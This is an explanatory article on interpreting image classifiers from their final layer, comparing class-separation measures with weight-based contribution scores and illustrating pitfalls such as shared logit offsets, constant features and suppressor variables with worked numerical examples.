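# Explaining a classifier from its last layer: which features separate the classes, and whether the decision depends on them

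## How a classifier's last layers turn features into a decision

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "daisy" or "tulip". Most image classifiers are neural networks, which consist of layers of numerical operations. The adjustable numbers in these operations, called weights, are set by training on labelled pictures. Nobody can follow the early and middle layers by eye. The last layer is much simpler, usually a weighted sum, so people who want to explain a classifier's decisions often start there. They look at which pictures make each number entering the sum large, and conclude that the classifier relies on beaks, water or snow. That inference has gaps, and finding them requires knowing how the last layers produce a label.

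### From filters to features

Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, which are built from filters. A filter is a small pattern detector that slides across the image, or in later layers across the previous layer's output, and records how strongly its pattern is present at each position. The resulting grid of numbers is the filter's map. Filters in the first layer respond to edges and patches of colour, while those in the last convolutional layer can respond to patterns as complex as the texture of feathers.

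*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) described the ResNets, a family of networks whose final layers follow a design that is now standard. The 50-layer version, ResNet-50, has 2,048 filters in its last convolutional layer, and each filter produces a map of 7 × 7 positions. The network then averages each map over its 49 positions, a step called global average pooling, which reduces 100,352 numbers to 2,048. These shapes can be checked with a few lines of code from Hugging Face's *Feature Extraction*, a manual page for a widely used library of image models.

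The 2,048 averages are the final-layer features, or "features" for short. A feature is a number inside the network, while a property is something in the picture that a person can name, such as a beak or a water background. Much of the literature calls both "features", which causes a good deal of confusion. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, distinguish them by writing "neural feature" for the number and "visual attribute" for the thing in the picture.

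Averaging a feature map discards the positions of its values. The last layer receives a feature value of 2 whether the map holds 2 at every position or 14 at seven positions and 0 at the other 42.

Older networks instead flattened all the maps into one long list and fed it to several dense layers, in which every output is a weighted sum of every input. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed replacing these layers with averaging, in a stricter form than the later standard, with one map per class whose average served directly as the class's score. VGG, the network presented in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014), still used the older design. It has two dense layers of 4,096 numbers each between the filters and the final layer, both followed by a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Its final-layer features are the 4,096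 numbers from the second of these layers. One can read the last layer's weights on these features just as well as in a ResNet, but each feature mixes many filters at many positions, so a weight no longer belongs to any one filter.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, removed the extra dense layers from several networks, put in a new convolutional layer and averaging, and retrained the networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. VGG's error rate rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. The error rate of AlexNet, an older network, rose more, from 42.6% to 51.1%, but adding two further convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9%. The simpler ending was therefore practical, and by 2020 *Do We Need Fully Connected Output Layers in Convolutional Networks?* (2020) described averaged maps as the more common input to the last layer.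 Vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, have no last convolutional filters, but they also commonly end in a list of features and a dense layer.

### From features to a decision

The final dense layer holds one row of weights for each class. It multiplies every feature by the matching weight in the row, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. The result is the class's logit, its raw score:

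$$z_c = \sum_k w_{c,k}\, f_k + b_c$$

Here $f_k$ is the value of feature $k$, $w_{c,k}$ is the weight that class $c$ gives it, and $b_c$ is the bias. Take a tiny network with three features, two classes and biases of zero, and a picture on which the features come out as 2, 1 and 0.5:

| | Value | Weight for A | Weight for B | Adds to A's logit | Adds to B's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
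| Feature 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Feature 3 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| **Logit** | | | | **2.0** | **1.3** |

The logit difference, A's score minus B's, is 0.7. It is positive, so the classifier answers A.

Logits can be negative and need not add up to 1, according to lecture slides from Western Washington University, so they are not probabilities. A final operation, the softmax, converts them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

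$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In the example, e^2.0 is about 7.39 and e^1.3 is about 3.67, so A's probability is 7.39 / 11.06, or about 0.67. The class with the largest logit always gets the highest softmax probability. With two classes, the probability depends only on the difference between the logits, so adding 5 to both leaves A's probability at 0.67.

To explain why the classifier chose A over B, one has to compare the two rows of weights, because somebody who reads only A's row can get a feature's role backwards. A's weights minus B's are 0.9, −0.6 and −1.0. Feature 2 has a positive weight for A, but a higher value of feature 2 moves the decision towards B because B's weight on it is larger.

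### Why people look at the last layer

Given the features and the weights, anyone can recompute the decision and calculate exactly how much each feature contributed to it. The earlier layers don't allow such a breakdown. In ResNet-50, a pixel affects a feature through dozens of layers with nonlinear operations between them, so the effect of changing that pixel depends on all the other pixels.

Teachers and researchers often split the network into two parts. Calvin University's course notebook *Image Embeddings* calls them the body and the head. In its example, the body turns a colour picture of 256 × 256 pixels into 1,280 features, and the head scores five kinds of flower using 1,280 weights for each. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, split the network the same way, into a "deep feature extractor" and a linear "decision layer".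 They hoped to keep the accuracy of deep networks while gaining the readability of linear models.

An exact sum can still have too many terms for a person to follow. On ImageNet, ResNet-50's last layer has about two million weights, 2,048 for each class. Wong and colleagues showed annotators five of the features that a class used, with their weights, but didn't tell them what the class was. They then asked which of three pictures the network would score highest for that class. The annotators were right 35.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. When the researchers replaced the last layer with one that used at most a few dozen features per class, accuracy rose to 63.0%.

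Some recent classifiers are designed to take this further. *DINO-QPM* (2026) adapts a large pretrained vision model so that each class uses exactly five averaged features. In its example, two similar birds, Brewer's Blackbird and the Rusty Blackbird, share four of their five features. Those four cancel in the logit difference, so the choice between the two species depends only on the one feature that each doesn't share. This makes the last layer very easy to read, but it doesn't explain what those two features represent.

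### The usual argument

Suppose that class A is "duck" and class B is "pigeon". Somebody inspects the last layer, notices feature 1, collects the pictures on which it is highest, and finds that they show broad, flat bills. The explanation that follows has three premises, though people seldom write them out:

1. Feature 1 differs between the classes: it is high on ducks and low on pigeons.
2. The last layer gives feature 1 weight in choosing between them.
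3. Feature 1 stands for a property P, here the broad bill.

Therefore the classifier tells ducks from pigeons by P.

Published methods vary this outline, and some skip premise 1 and go straight to the weights. Singla and Feizi multiply each feature's average value on a class by its weight, keep the five highest products, and ask people what the chosen features show. They state the step from feature to property as their key idea, which is that the visual attributes a model uses can be found by finding the neural features. They also add noise to the relevant parts of pictures and measure the loss of accuracy, so their case does not rest on the last layer alone. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) likewise scores neurons by how much they contribute to a prediction and makes pictures of what the top ones respond to, on the grounds that the most influential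 neurons encode what underlies the prediction.

Each premise needs its own kind of evidence. Premise 1 is a statistical association, which one can check by running pictures through the network and comparing averages. Premise 2 is a fact about the weights. Premise 3 is an interpretation, usually based on a handful of pictures or on activation maps that show where in a picture a filter responds. The conclusion is a separate claim about what would happen to the answer if the bird had a different bill.

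### Two questions inside "is it causal?"

Asking whether a feature is "causal" for a decision can mean asking whether the number inside the network affects the decision (the feature question) or whether the property in the picture does (the property question). The two questions have to be answered separately.

The weights are nearly enough to answer the feature question. If feature 1 in the example is lowered from 2 to 1 and the other two are held fixed, A's logit drops to 1.0 and B's to 1.2, so the answer flips to B. We can calculate this without an experiment because a change of size $\delta$ in feature $k$ always moves the logit difference by $(w_{A,k} - w_{B,k})\,\delta$. Ablation (replacing a feature's value with some baseline) only carries out this calculation for a particular $\delta$. The weights don't show how much a feature varies on real pictures, and a weight difference of 0.9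 matters little if the feature never varies by more than 0.01. They also don't show how close the two logits were to begin with, which determines whether a given change flips the answer. One pass over a set of pictures can measure both.

The property question is about the picture. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, gave it a definition. Let $C$ be 1 if the property is present and 0 if it is absent. Its effect on the classifier $f$ is

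$$\mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C=0)]$$

where $I$ is the image and "do" means that somebody sets the property and leaves everything else in the scene alone. Merely comparing pictures that happen to have the property with pictures that happen to lack it would not do. Street photographs with bicycles tend to have cars in them too, and a classifier can give high bicycle scores to pictures with cars while paying no attention to the cars.

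The weights can't settle this as well, because two networks can have identical last layers but compute their features differently. For example, feature 1 might respond to broad bills in one network and to water in the other. Most photographs of ducks show both, so feature 1 is high on ducks in both networks, and the pictures on which it is highest may be the same. Premises 1 and 2 hold for both networks. Yet painting out the water would change the second network's answer but not the first's. The difference lies entirely in the layers that compute the feature, so studying the last layer can't reveal it.

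Even a correct interpretation of the feature would not be enough. A property can act on several features at once, and what it does to the logit difference is the sum over all of them:

$$\Delta(z_A - z_B) = \sum_k (w_{A,k} - w_{B,k})\,\Delta f_k$$

We can read the weight differences from the last layer, but not the changes $\Delta f_k$, meaning how far each feature moves when the property is removed. Suppose that feature 1 does respond to water, and that removing the water lowers it from 2 to 1.5. That alone reduces the duck's lead by 0.45. But suppose the same edit also lowers feature 3 from 0.5 to 0.05. Feature 3 counts against ducks, with a weight difference of −1.0, so its drop adds 0.45 back to the lead. The logits are now 1.68 and 0.98, and the difference is still 0.7. All three premises are true in this case, but the water makes no difference to the decision on this picture.

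Goyal and his co-authors also built a case in which they could measure a property's effect exactly. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using pictures where 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Then they flipped the colour of each bar and changed nothing else. With enough training data, the network gave the same answers after the change, so colour had zero effect. TCAV, an explanation method that uses a network's internal activations, gave colour the maximum score of 1.0 on the same network. Goyal and his co-authors think the correlation between colour and class probably caused the wrong score.

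Bars on a plain background are a toy example, and they do not show that networks generally ignore such correlations. *Interpretability*, from Farhadi and Pratt's computer vision course (2026), covers the well-known opposite case, a classifier of wolves and dogs that turned out to detect snow. Colour was correlated with the class in the first case and snow was in the second, so a correlation between a property and the class cannot show whether the classifier depends on that property.

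Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that changing an internal activation in a language model shows that the activation affects the output under the conditions tested, but cannot by itself establish what the activation means. The same applies to a final-layer feature of an image classifier. Testing whether the decision depends on a property of the image requires changing the image itself. *OCCAM* (2026) removes one nameable thing at a time from a picture and records how the class scores change, without access to the network's weights or features.

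## Two ways to rank features: class separation and contribution

ResNet-50 has 2,048 final-layer features, which is too many to study individually. An argument that a classifier relies on broad bills or on water therefore depends on which few features someone chose to examine. People usually choose by ranking the features in one of two ways. Ranking by class separation compares how much each feature's values differ between the classes, which takes labelled pictures and the feature values but ignores the last layer's weights. Ranking by contribution uses those weights to calculate how much each feature adds to a class's logit, and it works on a single picture without a label. The two rankings can differ greatly, and each can mislead in a different way.

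### Measuring class separation

Take one feature and two classes, A and B. Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the feature's average values on pictures of each class, and $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ its standard deviations within each class. The simplest measure divides the gap between the averages by the typical spread:

$$d = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2)/2}}$$

If a feature averages 2.0 on ducks and 0.5 on pigeons, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each class, then $d$ is 3. Assuming bell-shaped distributions, a threshold halfway between the averages classifies about 93% of the pictures correctly. With a standard deviation of 5 instead, $d$ drops to 0.3 and the same threshold classifies only 56% correctly. Multiplying the feature by ten or adding a constant to it doesn't change $d$.

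With many classes, a common choice is the class selectivity index, which Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, borrowed from neuroscience:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here $\mu_{max}$ is the feature's average on the class where it is highest, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its average over all the other classes. For features that are never negative, the index runs from 0 (the same average on every class) to 1 (active on one class only). Unlike $d$, it doesn't depend on the spread within classes, and adding a constant to the feature changes it.

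The index also undervalues features that carry a little information about every class, as Morcos and colleagues point out. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and a feature takes the value 1.0 on every picture of the first class, 0.9 on the second, and so on down to 0.1. Its selectivity is only (1.0 − 0.5) / (1.0 + 0.5), or about 0.33, although its value always identifies the class.

Mutual information handles this case. It measures how much knowing the feature $F$ reduces uncertainty about the label $Y$:

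$$I(F;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid F)$$

$H$ is entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits. The staircase feature has 3.32 bits of mutual information with the label, the most possible with ten classes. A feature that is 1 on a single class and 0 on the other nine has a perfect selectivity of 1 but only 0.47 bits, so the two measures rank these features in opposite orders. Morcos and colleagues found a similar disagreement in real networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales activations during training, lowered the selectivity of feature maps but raised their mutual information.

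Mutual information has the reverse weakness when there are many classes. With 1,000 equally common classes, a feature that marks one class perfectly has about 0.011 bits out of a possible 9.97, so it would rank low. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) therefore proposes "Kullback-Leibler selectivity", which measures how far the distribution of the feature's values on each class differs from its distribution on all pictures, and takes the largest result. The perfect marker gets the full 9.97 bits. A feature that distinguishes a group of classes from the rest can also score well.

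None of these measures takes into account what the later layers do with the feature, though they are sometimes described as if they did. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) collects the pictures that activate a neuron most, weights their class labels by activation strength, and interprets a high index as a "strong contribution of this neuron to a single class". The index uses only labels and activations, so it measures separation.

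People also judge separation by eye. They use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which the whole list of features varies most, then plot each picture by its position along the first two and colour it by label. Clean clusters show that the features jointly separate the classes, even if no single feature separates them well. For example, if 100 features each have a $d$ of 0.3 and vary independently within the classes, their sum has a $d$ of 3, because the gap between the averages grows a hundredfold and the spread only tenfold.

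### Why separation is weak evidence about one feature

The last layer can only add up weighted features, so a classifier cannot be accurate unless some weighted sum of them differs between the classes. Training the earlier layers produces features for which this is true. One can see the pressure on each feature in the formula for a training step. On a picture of class A, training lowers the loss $-\log p_A$, where $p_A$ is the probability that the network gives to A. With two classes, the direction that lowers the loss for feature $k$ is

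$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_k} = (1 - p_A)(w_{A,k} - w_{B,k})$$

In the three-feature network, where $p_A$ is 0.67 and the weight differences are 0.9, −0.6 and −1.0, this comes to 0.30, −0.20 and −0.33, so the step pushes feature 1 up and features 2 and 3 down. On a picture of class B, the signs are reversed. Training therefore pushes every feature whose two weights differ toward different values on the two classes, whatever property the feature responds to. The earlier layers can't always move each feature independently, so a feature may not end up with different values on the two classes.

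Logits separate the classes almost by definition. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) excluded the output layer from their analysis in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* because it must be class selective in a classification task. Individual features in the layer before it need not be selective, but we should expect many of them to be.

Finding that feature 1 is high on ducks and low on pigeons does little to single it out. Several hundred other features may show the same pattern, including ones that respond to water, reeds or the photographer's usual distance from the bird. Some features will also appear to separate the classes by chance. If none of the 2,048 features truly differed between two classes, a test at the usual 5% level would still flag about 102 of them. Testing on new pictures can rule out these chance results, but it can't narrow down the features that really do separate the classes.

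### Contribution

A feature's contribution to a class's logit is its weight for that class times its value, measured from some baseline $f_k^0$:

$$C_{c,k} = w_{c,k}\,(f_k - f_k^0)$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), an early description of the DeepLIFT method, defines contributions this way for a whole network, by comparing each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. The contributions must add up to the change in the output. Most layers need special rules for this, but the paper shows that in a dense layer the multiplier is the weight, so the breakdown is exact. With a baseline of zero, the contributions to A's logit in the three-feature network are 2.0, 0.2 and −0.2.

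These numbers describe one picture. For their ranking of features for a whole class, Singla and Feizi average each feature over the training pictures that their network *predicts* as class $c$:

$$\text{importance}_{c,k} = \bar f_k(c)\; w_{c,k}$$

They mean this score to capture the feature's average contribution to predicting the class. It replaced a score from earlier work, which ranked features by their mutual information with the model's failures. The older ranking can miss the case they care about most, a background feature that gives the right answer on every training picture. There are then no failures, so the feature's mutual information with failure is zero. Its importance score can still be high, because that score depends on what feeds the logit, regardless of whether the answer was right.

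But both factors in the score involve only one class. The score leaves out the feature's average on pictures of pigeons and its weight in the pigeon logit, and either omission can let a feature score high for a bad reason.

### When a feature raises every logit

Take the three-feature network and add 1 to both weights of feature 2, whose value on the picture is 1.

| | Original weights | After adding 1 |
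|---|---|---|
| Feature 2's weights for A and B | 0.2 and 0.8 | 1.2 and 1.8 |
| Feature 2's contribution to A's logit | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Logits of A and B | 2.0 and 1.3 | 3.0 and 2.3 |
| Logit difference | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Probability of A | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Feature 2's contribution to the difference | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The two networks give the same probabilities on every picture, yet feature 2 made up 10% of A's logit before the change and 40% after it. Adding 3 instead of 1 would have raised its contribution to 3.2, making it the top feature for A ahead of feature 1. In all three cases, feature 2's contribution to the logit difference favours B.

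The probabilities stay the same because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function of the image to every logit can therefore change each logit's gradient arbitrarily without changing the probabilities. They conclude that a single logit and its gradient are "meaningless on their own", although many popular explanation methods use them. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) makes the same point about heat maps of important pixels. Two networks that behave identically around an image can have very different maps if the maps are computed from logits, but have the same map if it is computed from probabilities.

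Switching to probabilities has its own drawback, which Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate with a sigmoid, the two-class counterpart of the softmax. Suppose the score is the sum of two inputs. When one input is 100 and the other is 0, the first contributes 0.5 to the probability, which rises from 0.5 to 1. When both are 100, each contributes only 0.25, although each still adds 100 to the score. Probabilities can't rise above 1, so features that favor the same class split a limited increase. Logit differences avoid both problems because the shared amount cancels out and the differences don't saturate.

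Shrikumar and colleagues instead suggest subtracting from each weight the average of that feature's weights over all the classes. For feature 2 this gives −0.3 for A and +0.3 for B, with or without the added 1. With two classes the adjusted weight is half the weight difference, but with 1,000 classes it measures how much the feature favours A over the average class. If a feature has a weight of 0.6 for duck and 0.7 for pigeon, and an average of zero over all classes, its adjusted weight for duck is still 0.6, even though the feature counts slightly against duck when pigeon is the alternative.

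Plain gradient descent never changes the shared part, which is a feature's average weight over the classes. The gradient for a weight is $(p_c - y_c) f_k$, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and it always sums to zero over the classes. The average therefore stays at its random starting value unless weight decay, a common addition that shrinks all weights a little at each step, pulls it towards zero. In a network with 1,000 classes trained this way, the average should be tiny. Other training methods don't guarantee this, but it can be checked by averaging the weights. Even if the average is small, duck and pigeon can have nearly equal weights for a feature, so the comparison with a particular rival still matters.

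### When a feature never changes

Reading logit differences doesn't solve the other problem. We can add a fourth feature to the original three-feature network that equals 3 on every picture, with a weight of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. If we also lower the biases from zero to −2.7 for A and −0.3 for B, they cancel the new feature and every logit stays the same. Yet feature 4 contributes 2.7 to A's logit, more than any other feature, and 2.4 to the logit difference. It would top the importance ranking for A, even though it acts only as a bias and can't make the network classify two pictures differently.

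The solution is to choose a baseline that the feature actually takes, such as its average over a set of pictures. Feature 4 always equals its average, so its contribution becomes zero. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) demonstrates the general problem at the level of pixels. It compares two networks for handwritten digits that make the same predictions, although one receives pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Multiplying gradient by input, with zero as the baseline, gives different explanations for the two networks. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual one, also gives different explanations when the baseline is zero, but not when it is a black image.

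Which average to subtract depends on the question. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) multiply each feature by its weight for a class and subtract the average of that product over the class's own training pictures. This average is the same for every input, so it joins the bias as a constant in the logit. The remainder shows how pictures within a class differ, which suits their aim of finding things that appear in only some of the pictures. For instance, they found a bird feeder in 15% of the training pictures for the hummingbird class.

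The same baseline would hide a feature that responds to the bill and has the same value on every duck, because it never departs from the duck average. To find out what distinguishes ducks from pigeons, we can measure ducks against the pigeon average instead. The average logit difference on A's pictures exceeds the average on B's pictures by

$$\sum_k (w_{A,k} - w_{B,k})(\mu_{A,k} - \mu_{B,k})$$

Each term is a difference in weights times a difference in class averages. A feature with equal weights gets zero, and so does a feature with equal averages. Here is the four-feature network with made-up averages, a standard deviation of 0.5 for the first three features, and every picture classified correctly:

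| Feature | Average on A | Average on B | Separation $d$ | Importance for A | Term in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.0 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −2 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 2.7 | 0 |

The importance score ranks feature 4 first and feature 2 far behind. In the sum, feature 4 contributes nothing and feature 2 contributes 0.60 of the total of 1.95. Feature 2 matters because it is *low* on pictures of A, and the importance score misses this because it uses only A's average and A's weight. The sum still describes averages over two sets of pictures, so it can't show what decided the classification of any single picture.

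### What recent tools measure

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) based a method called CODEC on contributions. They used Integrated Gradients to calculate how much each channel (a filter's map) in selected layers of ResNet-50 contributed to the highest logit for each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. In the last layer, Integrated Gradients reduces to weight times distance from the baseline. They then compared the contributions with the activations.

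At every layer examined, contributions were sparser than activations. Many channels were active on a given image, but a few accounted for most of the effect on the logit. Sparsity also increased with depth. Unlike activations after a ReLU, contributions could be negative, so a strongly active channel could lower the logit. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions at some positions tended to have large negative ones at others. This link weakened in later layers, where a channel's contributions more often had the same sign.

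CODEC also groups channels that tend to contribute together, using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few patterns at a time. Although the autoencoder had no access to the labels, the patterns it learned from contributions matched ImageNet classes more closely than those it learned from activations, particularly in the middle layers. When Melander and colleagues removed 2% of the channels, chosen from the two patterns most closely tied to "black widow", accuracy on that class dropped sharply and other classes were largely unaffected. Across all 1,000 classes, they could disable a class by removing fewer channels when they chose them by contribution rather than by activation. On a vision transformer, contributions were again sparser than activations, but removal worked less well than in convolutional networks.

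These results are good evidence that contributions carry information about the output that activations lack. The problem with single logits remains, because CODEC's standard target is the highest logit rather than the difference between that logit and another class's. A channel that raises the logits of all spiders by the same amount would look important for "black widow" without helping to tell it from another spider. The grouping also uses only positive contributions, so it leaves out channels that lower a logit.

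Percentages of a logit need the same care. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) presents a classifier in which the contributions of learned "concepts" add up exactly to each logit, even when the concepts come from an early layer. In one example, a concept for the colour yellow contributes 4.3% of the "school bus" logit. One can't tell from that percentage alone whether yellow helps the classifier choose "school bus" over "taxi". But the classes share the same concepts, so one can calculate yellow's contribution to each of the two logits and subtract.

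*ChannelExplorer*, by Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, presents a recent interactive program for examining class separation. The program reduces each channel's map to a single number and shows the results in three views. The first is a scatterplot that places similar pictures near each other, by default using t-SNE, which preserves neighbourhoods better than long distances. The second compares two pictures by listing the most active channels for each, then dividing the number of channels on both lists by the number on at least one. If each list has 100 channels and 60 are on both, the similarity is 60/140, or 0.43. The third is a heat map with one row per channel and one column per picture. The columns are grouped by class, so a channel that responds consistently to a class appears as a stripe.

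By default, the heat map sorts channels by the distance between the classes' lists of values, summed over all pairs of classes. This distance isn't corrected for spread within a class, so noise can inflate it. For example, a channel with values 3 and 3 on two ducks and 1 and 1 on two pigeons has a distance of 2.8. A channel with 0 and 4 on the ducks and 4 and 0 on the pigeons has a distance of 5.7, although its average is the same for both classes. The second channel would show no stripe in the heat map, so it helps to look at the rows as well as their order.

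Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues say that their summaries describe how selectively channels respond to classes, not the channels' causal effects, yet they call the lowest-ranked channels "low-contribution". In the last convolutional block of InceptionV3, another ImageNet classifier, some of these channels responded to the borders or corners of every picture. To test whether such channels were needed, the researchers removed up to 74% of the block's channels, and mean average precision fell only from 0.500 to 0.498. They write that they removed channels "in descending order of importance", which literally means that the most separating channels went first. That would count against using separation as a guide to contribution, but the surrounding text suggests that they started with the lowest-ranked channels. Even if they did, a layer that works with a quarter of its channels may have so many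 to spare that removing the same number at random would have made as little difference.

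## When a feature separates the classes but is not used, and the reverse

A feature can separate two classes perfectly without affecting the decision, and a feature that doesn't differ between them at all can be essential to the classifier. An example with three features and six pictures can show both cases.

### Three features and six pictures

Suppose that a network has to tell ducks from pigeons. The label $y$ is +1 for a duck and −1 for a pigeon. The pictures also vary in brightness, $d$, which is −2 (dark), 0 (medium) or 2 (bright). All six combinations are equally common, so brightness carries no information about the bird. The last layer receives three features:

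- $h_1 = y + d$ responds to broad bills, but brightness raises it too.
- $h_2 = d$ responds to brightness alone.
- $h_3 = y$ responds to webbed feet, which are visible on every duck and no pigeon.

The weight differences, duck minus pigeon, are 1, −1 and 0, and the biases are zero. The logit difference is therefore $h_1 - h_2 = (y + d) - d = y$, and the classifier is right every time.

| Picture | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Logit difference | With $h_2$ set to 0 |
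|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark pigeon | −3 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Medium pigeon | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Bright pigeon | 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 (wrong) |
| Dark duck | −1 | −2 | 1 | 1 | −1 (wrong) |
| Medium duck | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bright duck | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Averaged features in real networks are usually not negative, but adding 3 to all three features would leave the logit differences as they are.

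$h_3$ separates the classes perfectly, but its weight is zero, so changing its value doesn't affect the decision. $h_2$ takes the same three values on ducks as on pigeons, so it scores zero on every measure of class separation. But setting $h_2$ to zero, which is also its average, cuts accuracy from 100% to 67%. Changing the weight on $h_1$ couldn't recover the lost accuracy, because when $h_1$ is 1, the picture is equally likely to show a medium duck or a bright pigeon, and no rule based on $h_1$ alone can get more than 67% right.

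The calculation that revealed the constant feature earlier, multiplying each weight difference by the gap between the class averages, also misses $h_2$. The products are 2 for $h_1$ and 0 for the other two features. The calculation only covers averages, whereas $h_2$ affects the spread within each class, reducing the standard deviation of the logit difference from 1.63 to zero.

### Suppressor features

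Statisticians call a feature like $h_2$ a suppressor. It carries no information about the class by itself, but it shares noise with a feature that does, so the classifier can use it to subtract that noise. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of background pixels in a photograph, which can indicate how the scene is lit and which a model can use to correct for brightness.

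Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a glucose test for diabetes given to patients who were told to skip breakfast but ate it anyway. In their simplified formula, the reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise. A reading of 125 is typical of a diabetic who ate nothing, but also of a healthy person who ate 100 units. Breakfast doesn't affect who has diabetes in this example, but knowing about it helps a doctor interpret the reading. For a given reading, a model that also uses carbohydrate intake will lower its estimate of diabetes as intake goes up, and someone who reads this as medical advice will conclude that a big breakfast protects against the disease.

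Ignoring features with small weights doesn't get rid of suppressors. If $h_2$ were half as large on every picture, its weight would have to be −2, twice the size of $h_1$'s, to cancel the same noise.

### From weights to activation patterns

In 2014 Haufe and several co-authors, who were studying brain recordings, proposed converting a linear model's weights into what they called an activation pattern. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, restate the conversion. For a single output it is

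$$a = \frac{\Sigma_h\, w}{\mathrm{Var}(w^\top h)}$$

where $w$ is the list of weights and $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance matrix of the features, a table of how each feature varies with every other. Each entry of $a$ is the covariance between one feature and the model's output, divided by the output's variance. In the duck example the output has a variance of 1, so

$$a = \begin{pmatrix} 11/3 & 8/3 & 1 \\ 8/3 & 8/3 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

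The weights are (1, −1, 0) and the pattern is (1, 0, 1). The conversion removes the suppressor and brings in $h_3$, which the layer ignores. Because the output here equals the label, each entry of the pattern is half the difference between the feature's averages on ducks and on pigeons, so it measures the feature's association with the class.

The activation pattern doesn't measure whether a classifier uses a feature. A second classifier with weights (0, 0, 1) would use only $h_3$, but it would give the same logit difference as the first on each of the six pictures, and its activation pattern would also be (1, 0, 1). The same holds for any weights of the form $(t, -t, 1-t)$, because the pattern depends only on the features and the output, not on the weights that produce the output.

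### Should an explanation mark the suppressor?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that an explanation method should mark a feature as important only if the feature is associated with the target. They call this the "statistical association property". Their main reason is how people use explanations. If a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex, the reader may conclude that the model favours one sex, when it may be using that input to remove the influence of sex from the others. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model corrects for sex, and a clinician who sees sex highlighted may wrongly take it for a risk factor.

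Haufe and his co-authors go further and question whether a model "uses" a suppressor at all. When the suppressor cancels the noise perfectly, the model's output is statistically independent of the suppressor. The duck classifier is such a case, because retaking a photograph in brighter light raises both $h_1$ and $h_2$ by 2 and leaves the logit difference unchanged.

The case for marking the suppressor uses a different criterion, which Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish an object's true attributes from the numbers fed into the algorithm, and consider what happens when one of these numbers changes while the rest keep their usual distribution. Their first example is a function that returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, on data where the two are always equal. They object to methods that give $x_2$ credit for being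 a copy of $x_1$. By their criterion, $h_2$ matters because raising it alone by 2 lowers the logit difference by 2, while $h_3$ doesn't matter.

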